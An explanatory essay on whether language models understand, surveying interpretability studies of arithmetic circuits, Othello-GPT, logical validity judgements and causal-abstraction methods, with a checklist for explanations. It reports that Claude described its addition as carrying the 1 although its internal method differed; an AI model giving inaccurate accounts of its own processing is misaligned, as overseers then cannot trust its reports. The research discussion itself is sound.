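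### From small worlds to large models

In all of these small worlds, researchers can list every state in advance and compare it with what they find inside the network. Othello has 64 squares, each with three possible states, and nothing is hidden from the players. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit flies that biologists study, and they warn against assuming that a network that can track a board could also track the open-ended world that people write about. Training larger networks on Othello doesn't remove this doubt, because they are still tracking a board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, all learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways.

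Evidence from language models that people use is more piecemeal. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers at Anthropic have traced circuits in the Claude 3.5 models for tasks such as planning a poem and suggesting a medical diagnosis. One circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku detects when a line of text is nearly full. It represents the number of characters so far and rotates that representation relative to the length of the line, somewhat like the rotation in modular addition. So general procedures do form in large models. But each analysis covers a particular task or prompt, whereas the five frequencies account for nearly everything the addition network does. The Claude 3.5 models are also from 2024, and researchers would have to look for such circuits again in newer models.

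Behavioural tests of large models have pointed the other way. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. The researchers then gave the models pairs of different clues that left the same arrangements possible, so any further clue that was acceptable after one should have been acceptable after the other. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1, and the best model scored 0.53. This is good evidence that the models didn't reliably treat equivalent clues as equivalent. Given the reanalysis of the taxi network, it is weaker evidence that they had no internal representation of the seats, since a network can have an accurate representation and still fail to track its current position in it. To decide between these explanations for a language model, researchers would again have to find the internal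 states that represent who sits where, change them, and check whether the model's answers change to match.

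## Whether a non-human method counts as understanding

When researchers find the method behind a model's right answers, it often differs from the one people use. The best-known example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately.

### Adding 36 and 59

To add 36 and 59, children learn to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry the 1, and then add it to the 3 and the 5. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude instead uses several paths through the network at the same time. One estimates only the size of the sum, treating the numbers as roughly 36 and roughly 60 and getting somewhere near 92. Another uses only the last digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

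Combining a rough estimate of a sum with the sum's last digit can give the exact answer. Whole numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so if the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the true sum is the nearest number with the right last digit.

The last-digit path relies on a small memorised table, like the one people use to add single digits. One feature becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it favours answers that end in 5. To test this account, the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, and Claude answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit and kept its estimate of the size. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is incomplete. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal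 that began in 1960. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is a valid method but not the one it had used. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it. The company also warns that its tools capture only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that some of what they show may be an artifact of the tools.

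### What a human method lets us infer

We know which sums the school method covers, which would be an advantage even if humans didn't use it. Carrying works the same way in every column, so a child who gets a few three-digit sums right, some of them with carrying, can almost certainly add nine-digit numbers too, given paper and enough time. We can't infer the same about Claude from the analysis of 36 + 59. To estimate the sum of two nine-digit numbers to within 5, the estimating path would have to be accurate to roughly one part in a hundred million, and nothing suggests that it is. Claude may have other paths for the middle digits, but researchers would have to look for them.

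Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that a person who can do a task can usually also explain it, predict the result, find mistakes and work out what would happen if something changed. A teacher who sees one of these abilities can therefore expect the others. Claude's false account of how it adds numbers shows that a language model's ability to explain a task may have little connection to its ability to perform it.

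In their earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz add an argument from parsimony, the use of a few principles to account for many facts. People take shortcuts, but they can also override them and look for a simpler rule that covers everything. Parsimony is a ground for trust because, when one rule produces every answer, each test bears on all the untested cases. A test of a system that relies on a hundred shortcuts bears only on the shortcuts used in that test.

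These are good reasons to be glad when a system uses a human method, but in all of them the method matters as evidence of wide coverage or of a link between abilities. A method that no person uses could provide both. The circular method for modular addition covers all 12,769 questions, which researchers know because they worked out the rule. A human method can also be bad. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a pupil who adds whenever a word problem contains "more" and subtracts whenever it contains "less". Plenty of children have done this, and it shows that they don't understand the problem.

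### Mechanistic chauvinism

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs substantially from ours, even when the model does as well as people or better. They summarize this attitude as "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds". They also use addition as an example. A giant table of stored sums would not make a model competent at addition, for the same reason that LOOK-UP fails on new times. A general procedure would make it competent, even if the procedure were nothing like ours. They care most about how general and flexible the method is.

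Millière and Rathkopf consider the objection that we have no standard but the human one, since human beings are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and language models learned from human writing. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities, but they think these should serve as what the philosopher Ali Boyle calls "investigative kinds". Researchers start by looking for a human ability without requiring every other system to have it, and their findings may lead them to describe the ability differently or to recognise abilities that people don't have.

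They also want evidence to be able to settle whether a model has a given competence. If the definition of the competence included how brains physically produce it, silicon computers would be excluded by definition, whatever the evidence showed. This is a strong argument against requiring biology, but a weaker one against requiring the human procedure. A silicon computer can carry the 1 when it adds, and evidence can show whether a particular model does. But there is no single human method for a model to match, and defining addition as carrying would exclude some people. Many adults would add 36 and 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, and nobody concludes that they can't add.

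### Bags of heuristics

Claude's way of adding is not unusual. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four freely available models, including Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced parts of each model's activity with activity from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to produce the right answers.

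Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One became active for subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it slightly raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded, for instance, when one of the numbers in the problem fell within a certain range. No single neuron picks out 158, the answer to 226 − 68, but their effects add up. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers ending in 8 and a third raises those of answers between 140 and 165. Then 158 is the only answer whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, counting a match when the cases that activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

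Whether the method is unreliable, as the phrase suggests, depends on how well its rules cover the possible cases. Each of the five frequencies in the modular addition network would also look like a poor heuristic on its own, but together they leave no gaps. The rules in Llama apparently do leave gaps, because Queloz and Beckmann report that these rules activate only for a restricted range of numbers.

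A closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B, also has a more general mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, who found that the model uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, it converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. The 28 neurons represent the sum on circles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, which is more than enough for months. But all six numbers divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle, and the model needs something else to tell such sums apart when it adds large numbers.

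Othello-GPT, which keeps an accurate internal record of the board, also relies on many small rules. A 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues, which Beckmann and Queloz cite, found rules that update certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. It also found "clock neurons", which track how far the game has gone and favour edge moves late in the game, when they are more common. The interventions on the board still show that the network uses its record to choose moves, but the network can have an orderly representation without an equally orderly procedure for maintaining it.

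Models also rely partly on memorised text. In 2025 Merullo and colleagues separated the weights where a small change worsens a model's predictions on many different inputs from those where it matters only in a few cases. According to Beckmann and Queloz, removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and the answering of factual questions from memory, but largely preserved the model's logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions from a supplied text. Evidence that a model recites therefore doesn't show that it only recites, and the same model can deserve different verdicts on different tasks.

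### The clock and the pizza

Even two networks that learn the same task from the same examples may use different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on addition modulo 59. Some learned the circular method described earlier, which the researchers call the Clock because it resembles working out that a three-hour meeting starting at ten will end at one. Others learned a method nobody had described before, which they call the Pizza.

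The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of combining their rotations. On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies on the line through the centre and 2. So does the point halfway between 6 and 10, on the far side of the centre. Both pairs add up to 4 on a 12-hour clock. Every possible answer has its own line through the centre, with a slice of the circle around each end, so the network can find the answer from the slice that contains the halfway point.

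The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway point between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The formula for the scores shows the same weakness. For two numbers a and b, a circle with frequency k gives the candidate answer c the score

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

The Clock's score is the second part alone. The first part shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. At k = 1, the correct answer to 16 + 15 scores 0.999, while the correct answer to 30 + 1 scores only 0.027, although both sums are 31. At k = 2, the correct answer to 30 + 1 scores 0.999. A network can therefore compensate for low scores at one frequency by using several circles with different frequencies. One Pizza network got 32.8% of the sums right when Zhong and colleagues limited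 it to a single circle, and 91.4% with three circles.

The method a network learned depended on design details such as its width and how strongly it used attention, which moves information between positions in the input. The Clock requires multiplication, which attention makes easier, while the Pizza needs only operations that simpler layers perform well. Some networks learned neither method, or ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

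If the Clock and Pizza networks both get the sums right, it is hard to see why only the Clock network should be credited with understanding, as someone who insists on the familiar method would do. A better reason to prefer the Clock is reliability. Each of its circles treats all pairs of numbers alike, whereas each circle in a Pizza network handles some pairs poorly and depends on the others to make up for it, so a tester has to check that they do. This reason would hold even if the Pizza method were the one people had always used.

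### Real understanding, but a weaker ground for trust

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that language models contain mechanisms that deserve to be called understanding, but that these work alongside memorised answers and crude shortcuts. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Nothing in the design limits how many mechanisms a model develops, and there seems to be little central control over which one determines the output. A worse mechanism may override a better one, as when models judge the logic of an argument partly by whether its premises are plausible. Even when a model succeeds at a wide range of tasks, we can't tell from its success whether it relied on a few principles or many shortcuts. They therefore think that a model's understanding can't justify the trust we give to minds that rely on fewer mechanisms.

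This undervalues the benefits of having several mechanisms. Pilots trust an aircraft partly because it has more than one way of measuring its speed. When researchers disabled a part of GPT-2 that retrieves a name from earlier in a sentence, other parts took over the job, a backup that a single rule would lack. Redundancy supports trust only if the mechanisms don't all fail in the same cases, which researchers can test.

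Queloz and Beckmann are more favourable to mixed methods in their 2026 paper. The word "polyphonic" echoes the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of Dostoevsky's novels, which contain many independent voices that the author's own view does not override. The paper compares a network to a jury whose members are replaced every day. Each day's jurors read the notes on the table, add their own, good and bad, and leave. The jury eventually returns one verdict, although no juror grasped the whole case. Each day's jurors represent a layer of the network, and the notes represent the internal state that the layers pass on.

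On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry" that the case has activated correctly and that controls the output. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its internal states match the relations in the subject that matter for the task, and that it uses this match to give right answers over a stated range of cases. It may be a coalition in which no member is sufficient. Queloz and Beckmann then describe two mistakes that this definition helps to avoid:

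- The heuristic exclusion fallacy is to conclude, because a crude shortcut contributed to an answer, that the answer didn't come from understanding. In 36 + 59, the estimate of 92 is crude, but it is part of a method that gives exactly 95.
- The localisation fallacy is to conclude, because a known good circuit was inactive, that nothing sound was at work. A 2026 study called *All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone. It found several sets with little overlap, and no single connection was indispensable.

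They also distinguish how deep a model's understanding is, meaning how accurate and general its circuitry is, from how strongly that understanding influences what the model does. Failures that look alike from outside can therefore have different causes.

| What is wrong | What happens inside | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing sound is present | The system has no circuitry that reflects the subject | LOOK-UP, asked about a time that isn't in its table |
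| Dormancy | Sound circuitry exists but stays inactive | Llama's arithmetic rules, outside the range of numbers that activates them |
| Misrecruitment | Sound circuitry is active but applied to the wrong thing | The taxi network, with a good map and the wrong position on it |
| Interference | Sound circuitry contributes but other mechanisms outweigh it | Models that match brackets badly until researchers amplify their more reliable mechanisms |

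In the bracket task, that amplification raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already had a good method, but it had almost no effect on their answers. High accuracy can be just as misleading as low accuracy. A version of GPT-2 accurately classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, but it relied partly on actors' names, and changing a name often reversed the classification.

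The definition allows non-human methods but requires strong evidence. The analysis of 36 + 59 supports the claim that Claude understood what it was doing in that sum, but gives little evidence of how far this understanding extends. A critic could also object that a claim of understanding is hard to refute, since a researcher who finds nothing sound in one part of a network can always suppose that something sound exists elsewhere. The requirement of control partly answers this objection. If a model keeps failing across a specified range of cases, any understanding in its circuits does not control its answers in those cases. Queloz and Beckmann accept tests on unfamiliar cases as indirect evidence for the largest models, which nobody can analyse completely.

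### Would people pass?

People would not do well if we demanded one parsimonious method, in full control, for everything they understand. Most of us estimate, remember and guess. Many people get the problem about Linda and the bank tellers wrong, and even those who know some probability theory sometimes do. Different structures in the brain can also perform the same function, which neuroscientists call "degeneracy", and this helps some people keep an ability after an injury.

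Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their shortcuts. The later paper claims more modestly that people's abilities are not unified by nature, but that education, conversation and writing have made them coherent enough for ordinary purposes. For example, somebody who learned Kepler's laws years ago may remember only fragments. If she has to explain them to her children, she revises her account with pen and paper until the fragments fit together. Her understanding is then partly the result of that work.

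Language models that write out their reasoning can also do some of this work. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2026 study by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that a model not yet trained to reason at length already had internal patterns for planning, checking and going back. When a simple program chose which of these steps to take next, the model closed most of the gap with a fully trained reasoning model. The model could evidently check its work but didn't do so at the right times. Queloz and Beckmann still think that people coordinate their partial abilities more reliably than current models do. That is a difference of degree, and a fair test of it would have to let the model write out its reasoning whenever it lets the person use pen and paper.

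## How the choice of criterion changes explanations of behaviour

People use the word "understand" to explain behaviour as well as to judge it. A teacher may say that a pupil solved an unfamiliar problem because she understands fractions. Under a strict criterion, nobody can truthfully explain an AI system's answer this way, because no AI system meets the criterion. They have to explain it by the text the model learned from or by its circuits. Under a lenient criterion, people can truthfully say that a model answered correctly because it understands fractions, or that it failed because it doesn't understand them.

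### Which explanations remain available

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we predict a chess computer's next move from its voltages and wiring. From the design stance, we predict it from what the parts of the program are for. From the intentional stance, we treat the computer as knowing the rules and wanting to win, and expect it to make a sensible move. Saying that a system gave an answer because it understands is an explanation from the intentional stance. Dennett thought this stance was justified wherever it predicts well, but someone with a strict criterion can accept such explanations of machines only as a manner of speaking.

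A strict criterion still allows many explanations of a system's behaviour, because they don't mention understanding. The neuroscientist David Marr said that we can explain an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. For example, the network that adds on a circle computes the remainder of a sum after division by 113. It does this by combining rotations, and computer chips perform the multiplications.

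Queloz and Beckmann argue that people who avoid the word "understanding" will end up bringing the concept back. They imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's surprising diagnosis. "Pattern matching" describes good and bad diagnoses equally well, and a score of 95% on a medical benchmark doesn't settle whether this diagnosis is good. She can't check the model's record on similar patients either, because which patients count as similar depends on what the disease is. She needs to know whether the model's processing follows the causes of disease or only superficial cues. Once she draws that distinction, they say, she is asking whether the model understands.

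They are right that the doctor needs some such distinction. But someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness can say that the model "tracks the causes of the disease" and still deny that it understands. That person and the doctor would predict the same behaviour and disagree only about a word. The choice of criterion matters in practice when it stops people from investigating, either because they assume that only word statistics could be at work or because they think "it understands" already explains the answer.

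### One error with two explanations

The argument "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" has a false conclusion, but it is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises (assuming that there are some canines). Language models often label arguments like this invalid. Perhaps the model doesn't grasp validity and only judges whether the conclusion sounds true, or perhaps it does grasp validity but the content interferes.

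Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested models on such arguments in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models that had to answer without reasoning first. The last column comes from a study of people by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), which used different arguments.

| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B | People |
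|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Plausible | 100.0 | 97.3 | 89 |
| Valid | Implausible | 60.9 | 60.9 | 56 |
| Invalid | Plausible | 67.5 | 90.8 | 29 |
| Invalid | Implausible | 98.0 | 97.1 | 90 |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the influence of content by how much accuracy improves when judging by plausibility would give the right answer. For Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy improves by 39.1 points on valid arguments and 30.5 on invalid ones, an average of 34.8. The average is 21.3 points for Qwen3-14B and 47 for the human participants.

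The two explanations predict different results if researchers suppress the influence of content. If the model judges only plausibility, it will have to guess, and its accuracy should fall to about 50% in every row. If the model can judge validity reliably but content interferes, accuracy in the two harder rows should rise to the level of the easier ones.

To suppress it, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the model's average internal activity while it judged validity and subtracted its average activity while it judged whether statements were true. They added 1.5 times this difference to the activity of one layer. The addition was the same for every argument, so it contained no information about which arguments were valid.

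In Qwen2.5-32B, the influence of content fell from 34.8 points to 7.2, but overall accuracy hardly changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% where plausibility had been misleading, and fell from about 99% to 86% where it had been helpful. Neither explanation predicted exactly this result. The model was still right far more often than chance, so it must be sensitive to logical form, but some of its earlier success had come from plausibility.

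Qwen3-14B fits the interference explanation better. Its overall accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%, which implies about 95% even where plausibility was misleading. However, the paper also reports 96.70% for this model when it reasons step by step, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. The researchers also picked the best-performing layer, which probably inflates the results for both models a little.

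Other researchers have looked for the part of a network that handles the logical form. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave GPT-2 Medium unfinished arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the right completion is C. They found a circuit that works roughly as follows:

1. Early parts of the network favour B, because the first premise contains the words "all A are B".
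2. Other parts detect that B occurs in both premises.
3. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, suppresses B.
4. Later heads copy C to the end.

When the researchers disabled this circuit, performance fell, and when they disabled every other attention head instead, performance recovered fully. With real words in place of letters, the circuit was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true. Replacing the subject of the argument (A in the example) does not change the logic, and with letters it barely changed the model's preference for the right answer. With real words it weakened that preference considerably on average, though the effect varied a lot. Kim and colleagues conclude that attention heads carrying knowledge of the world contaminate the circuit.

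This supports the idea of interference but is weak evidence that GPT-2 grasps validity. Completing an argument is a different task from judging one, and the researchers tested only valid forms. A mechanism that suppresses whichever term occurs in both premises would apparently also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, a conclusion that doesn't follow. GPT-2 Medium also reached 60% accuracy on only four of the fifteen valid forms.

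Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tried to correct the judgements of eight small models. They first added a fixed vector, calculated by subtracting the activity that accompanied wrong answers from the activity that accompanied right ones. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 78.3% to 85.1% but didn't improve Llama 3.2 3B. They then made the direction of the change depend on whether the model's activity on an argument looked more like its activity on valid or invalid examples, and Llama 3.2 3B rose from 77.8% to 92.6%. This isn't a fair test of the interference explanation, because the method used labelled examples of validity to set the direction in which it pushed each answer, but it does show that the model's activity contained information about validity that its answers didn't reflect.

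The human results make it hard to treat this kind of error as proof that a system understands nothing. People in the 1983 study accepted 71% of the invalid arguments whose conclusions they found believable, yet few psychologists would say that people have no grasp of logic. People also show more of this bias when they have to answer quickly, according to a 2005 experiment cited in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). Similarly, step-by-step reasoning reduced the influence of content on Qwen2.5-32B from 34.8 points to 9.6.

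Someone with a strict criterion can explain the same errors without mentioning understanding. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the direction for "valid" in the network's activity lies close to the one for "true", with an average similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. Its similarity to two unrelated concepts was below 0.15. Models in which "valid" and "true" lay closer together tended to make more of these errors, and adding or subtracting the "true" direction reversed many judgements of validity. This is a better explanation than "content interferes" because it specifies what interferes and how to change it. A lenient critic can also accept it as an account of how the interference works.

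### A successful prediction from training

The kind of explanation the strict side prefers has also successfully predicted behaviour. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is itself a likely piece of text, even in tasks where that ought to be irrelevant. They tested this with tasks including a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". Decoding is mechanical, so a likely message should be no easier to decode than an unlikely one. But GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

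The claim that GPT-4 understands shift ciphers gives no reason to expect it to decode likely messages more accurately than unlikely ones. A defender of the claim could say afterwards that habits of prediction interfere with the model's understanding, much as content interferes with judgements of validity. That may be true, but McCoy and colleagues had a reason to expect the gap beforehand. The gap alone doesn't prove that GPT-4 lacked the rule, since people also find sensible messages easier to decode. Its 13% accuracy on unlikely messages is stronger evidence that it lacked the rule, because anyone who reliably applied the rule to each letter would get most of those messages right.

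In 2024, the same group tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length. It was much more accurate, but it still did better and needed fewer tokens when the answer was likely. A model that writes and runs a correct decoding program should show no such gap, because the program shifts the letters whatever they spell.

Beckmann and Queloz point out that training a network to predict the next token doesn't determine how it will do so. McCoy's result is compatible with this. Facts about training can reveal where a model is likely to fail even when they don't reveal its procedure, and using them doesn't require a strict criterion of understanding.

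### When an explanation fits everything

A lenient criterion can make explanations of behaviour too easy to give. If understanding consists in carrying out the right computation, we need a way to tell which computation a system carries out. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, on a simple view of what it means to carry out a computation, almost everything carries out every computation.

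Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, so that four steps give A, B, A, B. A rock lying in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, numbered 1 to 4, in four seconds. If we define A as state 1 or 3 and B as state 2 or 4, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. With more states and a longer list of definitions, the same method would work for one run of a program that plays chess. Saying that a system played well because it was running this program would then explain nothing, since by this standard the rock would be running it too.

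David Chalmers replies that a program also specifies what would happen in other circumstances. If the chess program had received a different move, it would have given a different answer, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that. The system must also have separate parts that affect one another as the program's parts do.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this kind of requirement precise. Let L be a low-level system such as a neural network, and H a simpler algorithm that is supposed to describe it. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every change i that ω covers,

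τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Changing the network, running it and translating the result must give the same outcome as making the corresponding change to the algorithm and running that.

For example, a network is given two pairs of shapes and should output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one matches. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the shapes are circle, circle, square, star. Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. Researchers replace the internal state that supposedly records "the first pair matches" with the corresponding state from a run where the first pair didn't match. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change to yes. The proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect measures how well the algorithm describes the network.

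Even this is too easy to satisfy if τ can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task. The two most important assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it. A sufficiently powerful map can then recover the input from the layer, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an internal state that makes the rest of the network output that answer. The map contains the computation, as the list of definitions did in the case of the rock.

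The experiments are more striking than the proof because they include networks that can't do the task. With a powerful map, over 80% of swaps had the predicted effect in an untrained network meant to compare pairs. Another task was to predict a name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm for this task perfectly matched untrained language models, which consisted of random numbers.

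### Misleading interventions and rival circuits

Interventions with simpler maps can also mislead. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion". In a simple example, one neuron is at 1 when Kristi is the giver and −1 when Juana is, but nothing later in the network depends on it. A second neuron could change the answer, but it stays at 0 for every ordinary input. A researcher tests the diagonal direction between the two neurons by replacing the activity along it in a run about Juana with the activity from a run about Kristi.

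The neurons start at (−1, 0), and the replacement adds (1, 1), which moves them to (0, 1). This activates the second neuron for the first time and changes the answer. The network normally uses neither neuron to represent the giver and control the answer, but the change makes the diagonal direction appear to do both. Changing the first neuron alone would have exposed the illusion, because it would have had no effect. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that Makelov's definition would also count some good explanations as illusions, so the two groups disagree about how common the problem is.

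Another difficulty is that several circuits may explain the same behaviour, as in the repeated searches of GPT-2 on the names task mentioned earlier. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe two sets of connections that were each 100% accurate with every other connection removed. The sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. They call this close to the overlap expected by chance. It is about twice as much, since two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the network's roughly 32,500 connections, but it is still very little.

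A set of three connections was right 86.7% of the time on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full network lowered its accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%.

The choice of intervention also affects which parts researchers find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes two simple arrangements. If a computation needs every part in a chain, disabling any part will break it, so researchers who disable parts will find them all. If either of two parallel parts is enough, disabling one changes nothing, and they will miss both. To find them, researchers have to start with a run that fails and restore one part at a time.

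These results count against calling a circuit the only mechanism behind a behaviour, but they don't make every explanation equally good. The three-connection set supports a definite prediction about what happens when researchers remove two connections, and that prediction could have been wrong. Two descriptions also don't always compete. Williams and colleagues compare interpretability with biology, where one researcher studies an organ and another studies the molecules in its cells, and neither has the single correct description. Which description of a model is better depends on the aim, such as controlling its answers or predicting how it will handle new cases.

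### How to make an explanation informative

The simplest remedy for overly powerful maps is to restrict them. If τ can only rotate the network's activity or take weighted sums of its neurons' activity, it can't do much of the computation itself. In the experiments on names, linear maps matched the algorithm well only once the network had nearly finished learning the task. Sutter and colleagues warn that some networks may store information in more complicated ways that a linear map would miss. They know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Researchers can at least choose the kind of map before they see the results and report how much better a more powerful one does.

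A second remedy is to run the same analysis on an untrained network as a control. If the analysis finds the same algorithm there, finding it in the trained network is no evidence of what that network learned. The searches for separate circuits in GPT-2 would be more convincing with such a control, because a search that can switch 32,500 connections on or off is quite flexible.

Controls are just as useful for individual features. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it writes out its reasoning first. Removing the shared features made the original answer much less likely, while removing the same number of randomly chosen features had almost no effect. The amount of overlap was a poor predictor of how much the shared features affected the answer. When overlap was above the median,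 their effect was also above the median 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The most useful test of an explanation is whether it predicts cases that weren't used to find it. The powerful map that fitted the name task well failed on names that weren't in its training data. Geiger and colleagues also think that questions about which computation a system performs are best studied in connection with prediction and generalisation. Valentino and colleagues' vectors gave mixed results by this standard. When the researchers applied the vectors to a new reasoning task, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2 1B but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

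Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether models' explanations of their own answers help judges predict the models' other answers. Judges saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without the model's explanation and then with it. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might be changed to ask about a sports car. Explanations helped human judges, and they raised the average accuracy of a weaker AI judge by about 31 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. The weaker judge's gain may partly reflect a greater willingness to guess, since judges could decline to predict.

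An explanation can help people predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them. Claude's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 gives the right sum, although Claude used a different method. An explanation of what happened inside the model must therefore help people predict its failures and the effects of interventions, as well as its ordinary answers.

### A checklist for explanations that appeal to understanding

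Someone who reads that a model did something because it understands X, or failed because it doesn't, can ask these questions:

1. What does "understands" add? Replace it with a description of what the system can do or how it works. If nobody can supply one, the explanation only repeats that the model succeeded or failed.
2. What is the best rival explanation? It might appeal to common wording in the training data, the plausibility of the answer or the format of the test.
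3. Where do the two explanations predict different results? A valid argument with a false conclusion is informative, whereas one with a true conclusion is not.
4. Did the prediction come first? An appeal to interference is much weaker if somebody added it only after the model failed.
5. Would the same analysis succeed on an untrained network, or with randomly chosen features?
6. How much freedom did the researchers have in choosing the map, the layer and the strength of the intervention, and did they choose before seeing the results?
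7. Did the intervention supply the answer? A change that is the same for every question can't do so, but one that depends on the correct label can.
8. Does the explanation hold for new names, topics and wordings?
9. Would we explain the same pattern of errors in a person in the same way? If not, the reason should be a difference in the evidence or a requirement that the speaker is willing to state, such as consciousness.

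## How to set the bar for a particular use

People who ask whether an AI system understands something usually have a use for the system in mind. Chen and colleagues think no single account of understanding has to serve every use, and they suggest choosing an account that fits the system's role.

Someone who uses a system as a tool, for instance to translate a menu, mainly wants it to work. An ability-based account, which equates better performance with better understanding, suits that aim. Other people study a system to learn from it. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, plays better than any person, and researchers have searched its internal activity for ideas that human players could use. A player learns little from the fact that the program wins, so a model-based account makes more sense here. When the system is a social partner, such as a therapist, teacher or companion, its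 history with the person may also matter, and perhaps whether it experiences anything.

The owner of a tool may also want to know how it works inside, but only because this helps predict how it will handle new cases, whereas the chess researcher wants to understand the internal structure for its own sake. Roles can also change without anyone deciding that they should. A student may start by asking a chatbot for help with essays and end up confiding in it, and tests of its essay advice are of little use for predicting how it will respond to personal problems.

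### How sure to be

The use determines what a system has to be capable of, and the costs of a mistake determine how sure we need to be. Suppose p is the probability that the system meets the criterion, Y is the cost of wrongly saying yes, and N is the cost of wrongly saying no. The expected cost of saying yes is (1 − p)Y, and the expected cost of saying no is pN. Saying yes is therefore the cheaper choice when

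p > Y/(Y + N).

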